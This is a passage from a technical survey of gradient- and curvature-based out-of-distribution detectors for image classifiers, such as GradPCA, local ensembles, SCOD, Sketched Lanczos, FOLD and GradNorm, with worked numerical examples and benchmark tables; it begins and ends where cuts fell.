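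4. Keep the leading eigenvectors that together hold 99% of the sum of the eigenvalues.
5. Lift each of them into parameter space with $u_k = \bar G v_k/\sqrt{\lambda_k}$. The lifted vectors have length one and are perpendicular to one another.

For a new input, the detector subtracts the same $\bar g$ from its gradient. With $\tilde g$ for the result and $U$ for the matrix of lifted vectors, the score is

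$$s(x) = \frac{\|U^{\top}\tilde g\|}{\|\tilde g\|}.$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, and the detector rejects inputs that score below a threshold $\delta$. The method uses labels only during preparation. Using class means instead of individual gradients relies on NTK alignment, the tendency of same-class gradients to become similar during training.

Seleznova and colleagues describe the default output inconsistently, as the largest logit, the average logit or the sum of the logits. The average and the sum give the same score because they differ only by a factor of $C$, which cancels in the ratio. The largest logit generally gives a different score. The default gradient covers only the last layer, which keeps the method fast on small problems. On one graphics card, GradPCA processed 2,654 CIFAR-10 images per second, close to the 2,815 for the energy score. On ImageNet, where the last layer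 is much larger, it processed 103 images per second, compared with 458 for the energy score.

For an example, take a network with three parameters and two equally large classes, whose mean gradients are $(3,1,0)$ and $(1,3,0)$. The global mean is $(2,2,0)$, and the centred class means are $(1,-1,0)$ and $(-1,1,0)$. Then

$$\bar G^{\top}\bar G = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix},$$

which has eigenvalues 4 and 0. The first eigenvector is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and lifting it gives $u = (1,-1,0)/\sqrt2$. Centring has used up one of the two directions.

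| Gradient | After centring | Length inside | Total length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3.2, 0.9, 0.1) | (1.2, −1.1, 0.1) | 1.626 | 1.631 | 0.997 |
| (2.5, 2.4, 2) | (0.5, 0.4, 2) | 0.071 | 2.100 | 0.03 |
| (5, −1, 0) | (3, −3, 0) | 4.243 | 4.243 | 1 |
| (2.01, 1.99, 0) | (0.01, −0.01, 0) | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1 |
| (2.01, 2.01, 0) | (0.01, 0.01, 0) | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |

The first gradient resembles the first class and scores almost 1. The second points mainly along the third parameter, where neither class mean has a component, and scores close to 0. The other three rows show where the score goes wrong.

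### Two kinds of input that the score misjudges

The gradient $(5,-1,0)$ scores 1 although it is three times as far from the global mean as either class mean. So does every other point on the line through the two class means, except the global mean itself. With more classes, the same holds for any point that equals the global mean plus multiples of the retained directions, however large the multiples. A nearest-neighbour search on the projected coordinates would take this distance into account, but GradPCA divides it out.

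Gradients close to the global mean have unstable scores. The last two gradients in the table differ by only 0.02 in a single entry, but one scores 1 and the other scores 0. At the global mean, the formula is zero divided by zero. ID gradients are rarely close to the global mean if the class means are well separated. But if one class has a mean close to the global mean, all its images can get erratic scores. A detector could treat very short centred gradients as a separate case, which the published algorithm doesn't do.

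Detectors that apply PCA to features can also miss OOD inputs that lie mostly in the leading directions. *Detecting Out of Distribution Samples using Class Centered Residual Energy* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a class mean from a feature and scores the part that lies in the directions PCA discards. It adds a second score, which compares this remainder with the classifier's weights for that class, to catch OOD inputs with a lot of energy in the leading directions.

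### How many directions to keep

Suppose the class-mean matrix has eigenvalues 60, 30, 9.5 and 0.5. The first two make up 90% of the total and the first three make up 99.5%, so the 99% rule keeps three. On CIFAR-10, the exact share matters little, because any share above 90% typically keeps all nine available directions. ImageNet has up to 999 directions, and Seleznova and colleagues varied the share on two publicly released ImageNet networks. One was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, and the other was trained only on ImageNet. The figures are averages over four OOD datasets.

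| Share kept | Directions, pretrained | FPR95 | AUROC | Directions, ImageNet only | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 221 | 63.6% | 80.6% | 132 | 46.5% | 87.5% |
| 95% | 322 | 61.9% | 82.2% | 208 | 41.4% | 88.8% |
| 97% | 400 | 62.0% | 82.5% | 274 | 40.2% | 89.3% |
| 99% | 568 | 66.2% | 82.1% | 432 | 36.6% | 90.2% |

Using more directions steadily improved results on the second network, but on the first, both measures got worse between 97% and 99%. The effect also differed between networks on CIFAR-100. Raising the share from 90% to 99% improved AUROC from 93.0% to 94.0% on a pretrained network. On a network trained only on CIFAR-100, AUROC was highest at a 95% share, and FPR95 rose with every increase in the share.

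Seleznova and colleagues conclude that performance is largely stable, with changes of 1 or 2 points, and recommend the largest share that memory allows. This fits the AUROC figures, but FPR95 on the second ImageNet network changed by 10 points. They also found no way to predict the best share for a new network. Keeping too many directions lets more of an OOD gradient count as inside the subspace, while keeping too few makes parts of ID gradients count as outside, and only the second effect can be measured from ID data alone.

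### Setting the threshold

The algorithm takes the threshold $\delta$ as given. The benchmark measures, AUROC and FPR95, don't require choosing it in advance. Someone who deploys the detector has to set $\delta$ beforehand, on ID images that weren't used to train the network or compute the class means. Images that were used tend to fit the subspace better than new ones, which would make the threshold too strict.

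With 1,000 held-out images, setting $\delta$ to the 51st lowest score rejects 50 of them, or 5%. The share of future ID inputs that pass will then usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. With 100 held-out images, the margin is about 4 points.

These margins assume that future ID inputs resemble the held-out ones. Seleznova and colleagues computed their class means from the ImageNet training set but tested on ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test set. A threshold fitted to original ImageNet images might well reject more than 5% of ImageNetV2 images.

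Checking the acceptance rate for each class is also useful. If a detector for ten equally common classes rejected half the images of one class and none of the others, its overall acceptance rate would still be 95%. GradPCA could have this problem because it discards weak directions, which may include the one that distinguishes a particular class.

### What a low score proves

The theory starts from the result that, for any detector and any ID distribution, some source of OOD inputs makes the detector no better than guessing. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common, the error rate is $\tfrac12(1+a-b)$, where $a$ is the share of ID inputs the detector rejects and $b$ is the share of OOD inputs it rejects, so the error rate is at least 50% whenever $b \le a$. For example, a detector that rejects 5% of ID inputs and accepts every OOD input is wrong 52.5% of the time.

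The source in this theorem can be anything, including the ID distribution itself, so we can infer little from it about the OOD inputs a detector is likely to receive.

Seleznova and colleagues use it to justify their narrower goal of identifying the support of the ID distribution, the region where ID inputs can occur. Whether an input lies in the support doesn't depend on what other inputs the model might receive. But an extremely rare input still counts as ID as long as the ID distribution can produce it, so if camera noise could in principle produce any image, no image would be OOD. They also describe the support as the set of inputs the model can classify correctly, which is a different set because classifiers get some ordinary test images wrong.

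**An input is OOD if its vector lies outside the range of the ID covariance.** Let $h(x)$ be any vector that represents an input, such as its gradient, and let $S = \mathbb{E}[h h^{\top}]$ be its uncentred covariance over the whole ID distribution. For GradPCA, $h$ would be the gradient minus the global mean. The range of $S$ contains every direction in which ID vectors vary. The theorem states that if $h(x)$ lies outside this range and $h$ is continuous at $x$, then $x$ lies outside the ID support.

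Since $v$ is perpendicular to the range, $Sv = 0$, so the average of $(v\cdot h)^2$ over ID inputs is $v^{\top}Sv = 0$. The product $v\cdot h$ equals $\|v\|^2 > 0$ at $x$, and by continuity it stays positive for all inputs close enough to $x$. If $x$ were in the support, ID inputs would fall in that neighbourhood with positive probability, and the average would be positive, which is a contradiction.

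The argument requires no assumptions about the OOD inputs, and it applies to activations and logits as well as gradients. But an input whose vector stays inside the range may still be OOD, like the one with gradient $(5,-1,0)$. Continuity can also fail, for instance where the largest logit switches from one class to another.

**Estimation error weakens the guarantee.** In practice only an estimate of $S$ is available. Suppose that $S$ has rank exactly $C$, that its smallest nonzero eigenvalue is $L$, and that the estimate differs from it by at most $e$ in spectral norm. Seleznova and colleagues use their Davis–Kahan bound on the subspace's tilt to prove that an input is OOD whenever the squared score, computed with the estimate's top $C$ eigenvectors, is below

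$$1-\frac{2e}{L-e}.$$

With $L=1$ and $e=0.05$ the limit is 0.895, which corresponds to 0.946 for the unsquared score in the algorithm.

The same assumptions support a stronger guarantee. The vector of an ID input lies entirely in the true range, so by the Davis–Kahan theorem, at most a fraction $e/(L-e)$ of its length lies outside the estimated subspace. By Pythagoras, an ID input's squared score is at least $1-\big(e/(L-e)\big)^2$, so any input with a lower squared score is OOD. The table compares the two limits for $L=1$.

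| Error $e$ | Published limit | Stronger limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 0.9999 |
| 0.05 | 0.895 | 0.997 |
| 0.20 | 0.500 | 0.938 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 0.50 | none | 0 |

**The exact test detects nothing when the covariance has full rank.** If ID vectors vary in every direction that any input can produce, even slightly, then every input lies in the range and the test accepts it. In the three-parameter example, a variance of one millionth along both $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ would make $(2.5,2.4,2)$ pass. A detector that keeps only the leading directions would still reject it, but the exact theorem would no longer prove that the rejection is right.

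At the other extreme, Seleznova and colleagues give an example of a perfect representation, which equals a fixed nonzero vector on the ID support and zero elsewhere. The example doesn't work as written, because the zero vector lies in every subspace. Replacing zero with a nonzero vector perpendicular to the first would fix it.

### Whether real gradients meet the premises

The guarantee that allows for estimation error requires a covariance of rank exactly $C$, so every ID gradient would have to lie in one $C$-dimensional subspace. Wu and colleagues' measurements contradict this for gradients over a whole network. On CIFAR-10, the span of the class means held only 54% of a test gradient's squared length. If one assumed rank $C$ and an error of 0.05 anyway, a typical ID image would be classified as certainly OOD under the published limit of 0.895. Those gradients were rescaled and covered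 all layers, so the share for GradPCA's default gradient may be higher.

The smallest eigenvalue is a further obstacle when there are many classes. On the ImageNet-only network, 432 directions account for 99% of the variation between class means. The other 567 account for the remaining 1%, so the weakest accounts for at most 0.0018% of the total. If the true covariance had this spectrum, even the stronger limit would require an estimation error below half of that, or 0.0009% of the total. Variation within classes also counts towards the error, since under the premise there is none outside the subspace.

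Seleznova and colleagues add a theorem in which the error falls roughly as $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ images. (The printed statement divides by the gap between eigenvalues once more than the proof does.) The theorem contains an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, guaranteeing an error that small would take hundreds of billions of images, while ImageNet's training set has about 1.3 million.

In practice GradPCA needs far less. With class means from a tenth of the ImageNet training images, its AUROC on the same network was 90.3%, compared with 90.2% using all of them. So the theorems explain why projecting onto a subspace can work, but not the detection rates, which were measured where the guarantees don't hold.

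Even if in-distribution gradients had exactly low rank, detection would also require OOD gradients to lie partly outside the subspace. Seleznova and colleagues argue that they usually will, because gradients have many more dimensions than activations and a small subspace is therefore unlikely to contain them. This would be convincing if OOD gradients pointed in random directions. But in measurements by Wu and colleagues, 200 principal directions held about 24% of the squared length of a house number's gradient, compared with about 0.002% for a random vector with as many entries. In-distribution and OOD gradients have much in common because the same network produces both.

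*Position*, a paper arguing that supervised classifiers answer the wrong questions for OOD detection, gives the example of a classifier that has only learned to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently misclassify an aeroplane that has the features that distinguish the two. If the aeroplane's gradient resembled a cat's, GradPCA would accept it.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* describes a related problem in models trained on data from a single domain. Training compresses their features into a low-rank class subspace and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain. The paper studies features and logits, not gradients, but it shows why a more compact ID subspace isn't always an advantage, since the process that compresses ID inputs may compress OOD inputs too.

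### The Batch, Vec and DICE variants

Seleznova and colleagues have published their code, which lets the user change several parts of the method.

GradPCA-Batch replaces the class means with individual gradients from a batch of ID images and keeps 97% of the spectrum. On a pretrained CIFAR-10 network, using 5,000 images lowered the average FPR95 from 20.2% to 3.0% and raised AUROC from 96.0% to 99.3%. Using 1,000 images gave an FPR95 of 4.3%. The gain is probably this large because individual gradients capture variation within classes, which the class means leave out. But on a network trained only on CIFAR-10, FPR95 got slightly worse, from 36.8% to 38.1%, and AUROC improved by less than a point. Seleznova and colleagues ran GradPCA-Batch only on CIFAR-10 because it has to store one gradient per image.

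GradPCA-Vec runs the method separately for each of the $C$ outputs instead of combining the logits into one number. It produces $C$ scores, which the user has to merge. Its FPR95 was 9.8% on the pretrained CIFAR-10 network and 38.4% on the other, so it too helped only with pretrained features. The computation grows with the number of classes, which makes it impractical for ImageNet.

GradPCA+DICE adds DICE-style pruning by setting a fraction $p$ of the entries in the class-mean gradients to zero before PCA. The paper is inconsistent about how the method chooses these entries. One appendix ranks them by the size of the network's parameters, and another appears to rank them by the size of the gradient entries.

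With $p = 0.8$, FPR95 fell from 66.2% to 55.9% on the pretrained ImageNet network. It rose from 36.6% to 38.9% on the ImageNet-only network, and also rose on the pretrained CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. Seleznova and colleagues chose 0.8 because it helped most on the pretrained ImageNet test, although 0.9 did slightly better there. They picked the setting on the same OOD data they report, so the 10-point gain is probably optimistic. They use the untuned default for their main comparison.

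### Sensitivity to the random seed and to wrong labels

Two networks with the same design and training data can differ because training starts from random weights and visits the images in random order. To measure the effect on GradPCA, Seleznova and colleagues trained VGG16, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds. The networks were almost equally accurate, but GradPCA's average AUROC over six OOD datasets ranged from 86.2% to 89.8%, and its average FPR95 from 53.9% to 64.3%.

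They call this variation mild, which is reasonable for the averages, but it was much larger on single datasets. With house numbers as OOD data, FPR95 was 37.1% for one seed and 64.9% for another. A lead of a point or two over another detector on a single trained network could therefore disappear with a different seed. The experiment didn't run other methods on the same ten networks, so it doesn't show whether GradPCA is steadier than they are.

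GradPCA was also tested on networks trained with some of the labels corrupted. With correct labels, test accuracy was 88% and GradPCA's average AUROC was 86.5%. With 20% of the labels corrupted, accuracy fell to 72% and AUROC to 76.3%. With 50% corrupted, accuracy was 41% and AUROC was 60.4%, and with 80% corrupted, both were close to chance.

This is only weak evidence that GradPCA depends on class structure in the gradients, because other detectors would probably also fail on a network that has learned little about its images. It does suggest that GradPCA needs more than concentrated gradients. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the average training gradient still lay largely in a few directions when the labels were random, and GradPCA would have no meaningful class means to use in that case.

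## Scoring the directions that training data leave unconstrained

GradPCA checks how much of a gradient lies in the directions where in-distribution gradients vary most. Other detectors use the opposite end of the spectrum, the directions in which the training loss hardly curves. Moving the parameters along such a direction leaves the loss almost unchanged, so the training data don't determine the parameters' position along it. If the network's output for an input depends on that position, the training data don't determine that output either.

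For example, suppose a linear model computes $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and is trained on the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, with targets 2 and 4. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit these data perfectly, and all such pairs predict 6 for the new input $(3,3)$. But for the input $(3,1)$, the weights $(1,1)$ predict 4, $(2,0)$ predict 6 and $(0,2)$ predict 2. These predictions differ because the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input itself, and $(3,1)$ has a component along $(1,-1)$, the direction that the training data leave unconstrained.

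*Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) calls such a prediction underdetermined. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) explains that training runs of a large network with different random seeds can end at different points of the same flat basin and then disagree about OOD inputs. But being underdetermined and being OOD are different properties. The input $(300,300)$ is far from the training data, yet every pair of weights that fits the data predicts 600.

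### The inverse-curvature score

The Laplace approximation, a standard way to estimate uncertainty about parameters, turns this idea into a score. It treats the total training loss $L(\theta)$ as the negative logarithm of a probability, so parameters with a lower loss are more plausible. A Gaussian prior with variance $1/c$ in every direction adds $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained parameters and $H$ the Hessian of $L$ there. At a minimum the first-order terms vanish, which leaves

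$$L(\theta)+\tfrac{c}{2}\|\theta\|^2 \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^{\top}(H+cI)(\theta-\theta^*).$$

This is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian density centred on $\theta^*$, with covariance $(H+cI)^{-1}$. For small parameter changes, the output on input $x$ changes by about $g^{\top}(\theta-\theta^*)$, where $g$ is the per-sample gradient. The variance of the output is therefore

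$$g^{\top}(H+cI)^{-1}g = \sum_i \frac{(v_i^{\top}g)^2}{\lambda_i+c},$$

where $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $H$. A high variance counts as a sign of an OOD input. The constant $c$ is called the damping, and it keeps directions with zero curvature from producing an infinite score. Many methods replace the Hessian with the Fisher information, which is close to it in a well-trained network and has no negative eigenvalues.

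Suppose a network has three parameters, $H$ has eigenvalues 100, 1 and 0 along them, and $c=1$. The gradient $(10,1,0)$ scores $100/101 + 1/2 + 0 = 1.49$, and $(1,1,3)$ scores $1/101+1/2+9=9.51$. The table includes two more gradients.

| Gradient | Length | Length along the top direction | Share of length along it | Inverse-curvature score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0) | 10.05 | 10 | 0.995 | 1.49 |
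| (1, 1, 3) | 3.32 | 1 | 0.30 | 9.51 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.095 |
| (100, 0, 0) | 100 | 100 | 1 | 99 |

Of the first two gradients, the new score and both projection measures rank $(1,1,3)$ as less familiar. A detector that uses the norm gives the same ranking only if it treats short gradients as unfamiliar, as GradNorm does. If it treats long gradients as unfamiliar, it flags $(10,1,0)$, which is about three times as long.

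The other two rows show how much the new score still depends on the gradient's length. The third gradient is the second divided by ten, so the same share of it lies along the top direction, but its score is a hundred times lower, which makes its input look more familiar than the first. The last gradient lies entirely in the direction that training determined best, yet it gets the highest score. That score is reasonable as an estimate of the output's variance, because a very sensitive output is uncertain even when the parameters are known quite precisely, but it is much weaker as evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

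The damping constant $c$ controls this dependence. As $c$ approaches zero, the directions with no curvature dominate the sum. As $c$ grows far beyond the largest eigenvalue, the score becomes proportional to $\|g\|^2$ and no longer depends on the spectrum. With $c=1{,}000$, the first two gradients score 0.092 and 0.011, so their order reverses.

### Computing the score from the large eigenvalues

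For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, the Fisher information has at most 500,000 nonzero eigenvalues, one for each image and class, so more than 95% of the 11 million directions have no curvature by this measure. Nobody could store all of those directions, but the score doesn't require them. Because $\frac{1}{\lambda+c}=\frac1c\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+c}\right)$, it equals

$$\frac1c\left[\|g\|^2-\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+c}(v_i^{\top}g)^2\right].$$

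A detector can start from the gradient's squared length and subtract the contributions of the $k$ largest eigenvalues. This treats every other direction as completely unconstrained, so the result is never below the exact score. With $k = 1$, the first two gradients in the table score 1.99 and 10.01 instead of 1.49 and 9.51.

Assigning zero variance to the unconstrained directions would stop the detector from recognising inputs that are unusual in those directions. *Stochastic Lanczos Quadrature for Computational Uncertainty in Linear Algebra* (2026) criticises common simplifications of the Hessian for treating the directions they discard this way, which makes the model look too certain. If the third direction in the example had zero variance, $(1,1,3)$ would score 0.51 and appear more familiar than $(10,1,0)$.

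A diagonal approximation, which keeps one curvature value per parameter, can also fail. For the two-weight model with squared-error loss, every entry of $H$ is 5. With $c=1$, the full matrix gives 1.64 for $(3,3)$ and 2.73 for $(3,1)$, the underdetermined input. The diagonal gives 3.00 and 1.67, reversing the order, because its entries reflect that the data constrain each weight but not that they constrain only the sum.

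Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) keeps more of the matrix than a diagonal approximation does. It ignores interactions between layers and writes each layer's block as a product of two smaller matrices (*Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection*, 2026). However, for models that produce embedding vectors, *Uncertainty-driven Embedding Convolution* (2025) found no measurable improvement in uncertainty estimates over a diagonal approximation.

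### Storing the constrained directions

Madras and colleagues' local ensembles method finds the top $k$ eigenvectors of the Hessian, which form the columns of $U$, and scores an input by the length of the part of its gradient $g$ outside their span, $\|g-UU^{\top}g\|$. Unlike GradPCA's score, this score uses directions that come from curvature and doesn't divide by the gradient's total length. Madras and colleagues show that if the parameters vary randomly and equally in all directions outside that span, the standard deviation of the output is, to first order, proportional to this score.

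The score leaves out the eigenvalues because an undamped inverse is unstable when the training data leave directions unconstrained. Eigenvalues of 0.001 and 0.0001 both mean that a direction is nearly flat, but their inverses differ by a factor of ten. The drawback is a sharp cut-off at $k$. If $k$ is too small, the score includes well-determined directions, and if $k$ is too large, it leaves out unconstrained ones. In a small regression problem, two eigenvectors gave an AUROC above 90%, and ten worked best.

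*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (2026) argues that stopping early may improve the uncertainty estimate because it treats directions with tiny singular values as unconstrained. Gradient descent makes almost no progress along these directions, and some of their singular values might be exactly zero without rounding error.

Local ensembles find the eigenvectors with the Lanczos algorithm, which is related to power iteration and builds a set of perpendicular directions by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix. Storing $k$ eigenvectors takes $kp$ numbers for a network with $p$ parameters, and Madras and colleagues name this memory as the method's main constraint.

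*Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) introduces SCOD, which uses the Fisher information instead. SCOD scores an input by the expected change in the predicted distribution, measured by KL divergence, when the parameters vary according to the Laplace approximation. In one pass over the data, it compresses the Fisher matrix into a sketch by multiplying it by random matrices, then recovers the leading eigenvectors from the sketch. To recover $k$ eigenvectors, the recommended sketch needs at least $6k+4$ vectors, each as long as the parameter list. On a network with 7 million parameters, GPU memory limited SCOD to 12 eigenvectors.

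SCOD keeps the damped eigenvalue weights, but Sharma and colleagues found that the prior's variance hardly affected detection unless it was very small. This is expected from the formula, because the retained eigenvalues are usually far above $c$, so $\lambda/(\lambda+c)$ is close to 1, and SCOD leaves out the small eigenvalues for which damping would matter. In practice, SCOD therefore treats the spectrum almost the same way as local ensembles do.

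Miani, Beretta and Hauberg (2024), in *Sketched Lanczos uncertainty score*, reduce the memory by compressing the eigenvectors. The basic Lanczos algorithm needs only its last three vectors, so their method multiplies each vector by a random matrix, keeps the resulting $s$ numbers and discards the older originals. After the last step, it makes the compressed vectors perpendicular to one another. Random compression approximately preserves lengths and inner products, so compressing a new gradient with the same matrix gives approximately the right projection length.

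| Method | Matrix | Numbers stored for testing | Memory for preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local ensembles | Hessian | $kp$ | about $kp$ |
| SCOD | Fisher information | $kp$ | at least $(6k+4)p$ |
| Sketched Lanczos | Gauss–Newton matrix | $p+s(k+1)$ | $4p+s(k+1)$ |

For a softmax classifier, the Gauss–Newton matrix is the Fisher information multiplied by the number of training samples. With a network of 4 million parameters and room to store 12 million numbers at test time, local ensembles could store three directions exactly, while Sketched Lanczos with $s=80{,}000$ could store 99 approximately. Fewer than 99 may be useful, because rounding errors make the basic Lanczos algorithm find some eigenvectors several times.

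### Where the score helps

Madras and colleagues tested whether their score predicts how much trained networks disagree. They trained 20 networks that differed only in the random seed and compared each test input's average score with the spread of the 20 predictions. The correlation was 0.87 on wine-quality data, 0.76 on both house prices and shellfish ages, and 0.50 on diabetes data.

A harder test used photographs of celebrities. The training set included only images in which the label, such as "male", matched a second attribute, such as wearing eyeglasses. The detector had to flag images in which the two differed. Madras and colleagues tried the gradient of the prediction and the gradient of the loss. For the loss, they took the lowest score over all possible labels. Over four pairs of attributes, the loss version had an average AUROC of 59.1%, compared with 57.7% for maximum softmax probability.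 The prediction version averaged 50.2%, no better than chance, although it was the best method on one of the pairs.

The classifiers got between 90% and 98% of the mismatched images wrong. A network that favored neither attribute would be wrong about half the time, so these networks were relying on the second attribute. Either rule fit the training data, but small parameter changes around one solution may not reveal the other. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that a local method can't replace an ensemble of separately trained networks, which may reach quite different solutions.

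Sharma and colleagues compared SCOD with local ensembles, deep ensembles of five networks, and softmax entropy, which measures how evenly a classifier spreads its probabilities. The table shows AUROC. The first three tasks are regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class.

| Task and OOD data | SCOD, all layers | SCOD, last layers | Local ensembles | Deep ensemble | Softmax entropy |
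|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of red wine; white wine | 96.6% | 96.3% | 93.3% | 87.0% | – |
| Rotation of a digit; new angles and digits | 90.9% | 95.2% | 67.7% | 78.8% | – |
| Aircraft position on a runway; new weather and times of day | 99.5% | 100.0% | 84.2% | 100.0% | – |
| Digits 0 to 4; other digits and clothing | 96.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 95.8% |
| Five CIFAR-10 classes; TinyImageNet | 90.8% | 93.2% | 91.9% | – | 92.2% |

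The score is most useful in regression, where networks output a number without any measure of confidence, so there is no softmax baseline. For classification, the gains are small. On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version of SCOD scored one point higher than softmax entropy in AUROC but lower in area under the precision–recall curve (90.5% compared with 91.7%). It took 57 milliseconds per image, compared with 11 for softmax entropy and 141 for SCOD on all layers.

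SCOD's result in classification also partly reflects the network's own uncertainty. The score starts from the trace of the test input's Fisher information, which for the final layer's weights is $\|h\|^2\big(1-\sum_c p_c^2\big)$. The second factor is large when the prediction is uncertain, regardless of which directions the training data leave unconstrained. Nguyen, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Rao Sensitivity for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Neural Networks*, use the trace itself to measure sensitivity and find that it is higher on OOD inputs. They identify the same two components, feature magnitude and output uncertainty, and discuss the limits of multiplying them. For example, an OOD input may have an uncertain prediction, which raises the trace, but a short feature vector, which lowers it.

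Sketched Lanczos avoids this dependence on test-time confidence by adding up the gradients of all the outputs without weighting them by probability. With memory limited to three times the number of parameters, it usually beat local ensembles. For a network trained on celebrity faces, it raised AUROC from 93% to 95% against photographs of food and from 67% to 72% against held-out kinds of face. For a 200-million-parameter transformer trained on ImageNet without certain classes, its AUROC averaged 62% over eight of those classes, compared with 58% for local ensembles.

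The absolute figures are weak. For a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 76% against house numbers and 54% against CIFAR-100. For a simple network trained on handwritten digits, it was 26% against images of clothing, so the clothing usually scored as more familiar than the digits. The diagonal Laplace approximation reached 94% there, despite its theoretical weakness. Miani and colleagues compared only methods that estimate uncertainty from parameter variation or from several networks, so their results don't show an advantage over activation-based detectors.

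### FOLD and the curvature of the test data

The methods so far compare a test gradient with the curvature of the training loss. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the curvature of the loss on the test data. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue was 203 on ID data, 1,228 on near OOD data and 3,417 on far OOD data. For an ImageNet network, the figures were 702, 1,171 and 1,972.

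The order is consistent, but the averages hide large differences between datasets. On CIFAR-10, house numbers gave 6,978, while Places365 scenes, also a far OOD set, gave 1,710, not much above the 1,398 for the near OOD set TinyImageNet. Less confident predictions alone should also cause some increase, because the Fisher part of the Hessian grows as the class probabilities spread out.

Computing a parameter Hessian for every input would be slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses the Hessian of the energy score with respect to the feature $h$. It first shortens the feature to $\tilde h = h/\|h\|^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and computes the class probabilities $\tilde p$ from $\tilde h$. The score is

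$$S(x)=\operatorname{tr}\!\big(W^{\top}(\operatorname{diag}(\tilde p)-\tilde p\tilde p^{\top})W\big)=\sum_c \tilde p_c\,\|w_c-\bar w\|^2,\qquad \bar w=\sum_c\tilde p_c w_c,$$

where $w_c$ is the row of the final weight matrix $W$ that belongs to class $c$. A high score means OOD. The second form, which follows from multiplying out the trace, shows that FOLD measures how widely the weight vectors of the plausible classes are spread.

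If all these weight vectors have length $r$ and are perpendicular to one another, the score is $r^2(1-\sum_c\tilde p_c^2)$, which depends only on the probabilities. If some pairs of weight vectors are more similar than others, the score also depends on which classes share the probability. An even split between two classes scores $\|w_1-w_2\|^2/4$, so a split between two similar breeds of dog can score much lower than a split between a dog and a lorry.

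This would explain why the feature Hessian helped most on datasets with many classes. On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it reached an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 86.4% for the trace of the logit Hessian, which ignores the weight vectors. The two performed about the same on CIFAR-10. However, FOLD ignores the parts of $h$ that don't affect the classifier's logits, except for their contribution to the feature's length. Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025) found in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the components with the least influence on the output separate far OOD data better than the raw activations do.

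A long feature vector makes the predicted probabilities almost certain and the curvature almost zero, and shortening the vector prevents this. On CIFAR-10, shortening lowered FOLD's FPR95 from 51.4% to 29.4%. Applying the same step to maximum softmax probability gave an FPR95 of 27.8% and an AUROC of 92.0%, against FOLD's 92.5%. On ImageNet-200, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other on both measures, so the curvature formula adds little once the features are shortened.

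The best $\alpha$ is about 1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for ImageNet. Park and colleagues choose it using a separate set of OOD images. A second version, AutoFOLD, chooses it using only ID images and simulates OOD ones by deleting the logit of the correct class. AutoFOLD worked equally well on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it reduced AUROC from 81.9% to 79.8%.

Park and colleagues also prove that OOD data have a larger expected trace than ID data in a two-class model with Gaussian features. The proof assumes that the shift doesn't move the class means further from the decision boundary, so it covers OOD inputs that make the classifier less confident. If the features move away from the boundary, the trace falls. The measured trend also has an exception on CIFAR-100, where the trace of the feature Hessian rose from 0.55 on ID data to 1.39 on near OOD data, then fell to 1.26 on far OOD data.

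FOLD's design suggests that much of the difference in parameter curvature is available from the forward pass with almost no extra computation. This doesn't make parameter gradients redundant, because FOLD doesn't identify which directions the training data constrained. Park and colleagues tested no detector based on parameter gradients, so their results don't show how much information is lost by using the forward pass instead.

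## Checking whether a gradient score contains more than the activations do

Some gradient scores can be computed exactly from the forward pass alone. In 2022, Igoe and colleagues examined the gradient-based detectors of the time and concluded that GradNorm, the strongest of them, used only the network's features and predicted probabilities.

### What a gradient norm consists of

GradNorm's error signal at the final layer is $p-u$, the prediction minus the uniform distribution, so the gradient of the weights is $(p-u)h^{\top}$. Adding up the absolute values of all the entries gives

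$$\sum_{c}\sum_j |p_c-u_c|\,|h_j| = \|p-u\|_1\,\|h\|_1 .$$

The feature $(2,1)$ gives a factor of 3 and the prediction $(0.90, 0.05, 0.05)$ gives a factor of 1.133, so the score, their product, is 3.4. For the feature $(1,0.5)$ and the prediction $(0.4,0.3,0.3)$, the factors are 1.5 and 0.133, and the score is 0.2. The first score is 17 times the second. The longer feature accounts for a factor of 2 and the more confident prediction for a factor of 8.5.

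Huang and colleagues derived this product when they introduced GradNorm. They found that both factors tend to be larger for ID images and that the product detects OOD images better than either factor alone. They also proposed future work that combines information from gradients with information from the network's output. GradNorm already does this, because its factor $\|p-u\|_1$ depends only on the output.

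ExGrad, the gradient score that Igoe and colleagues proposed, also splits into two factors. For label $k$, the L1 norm of the final-layer gradient is $2(1-p_k)\|h\|_1$, and averaging over the predicted probabilities gives

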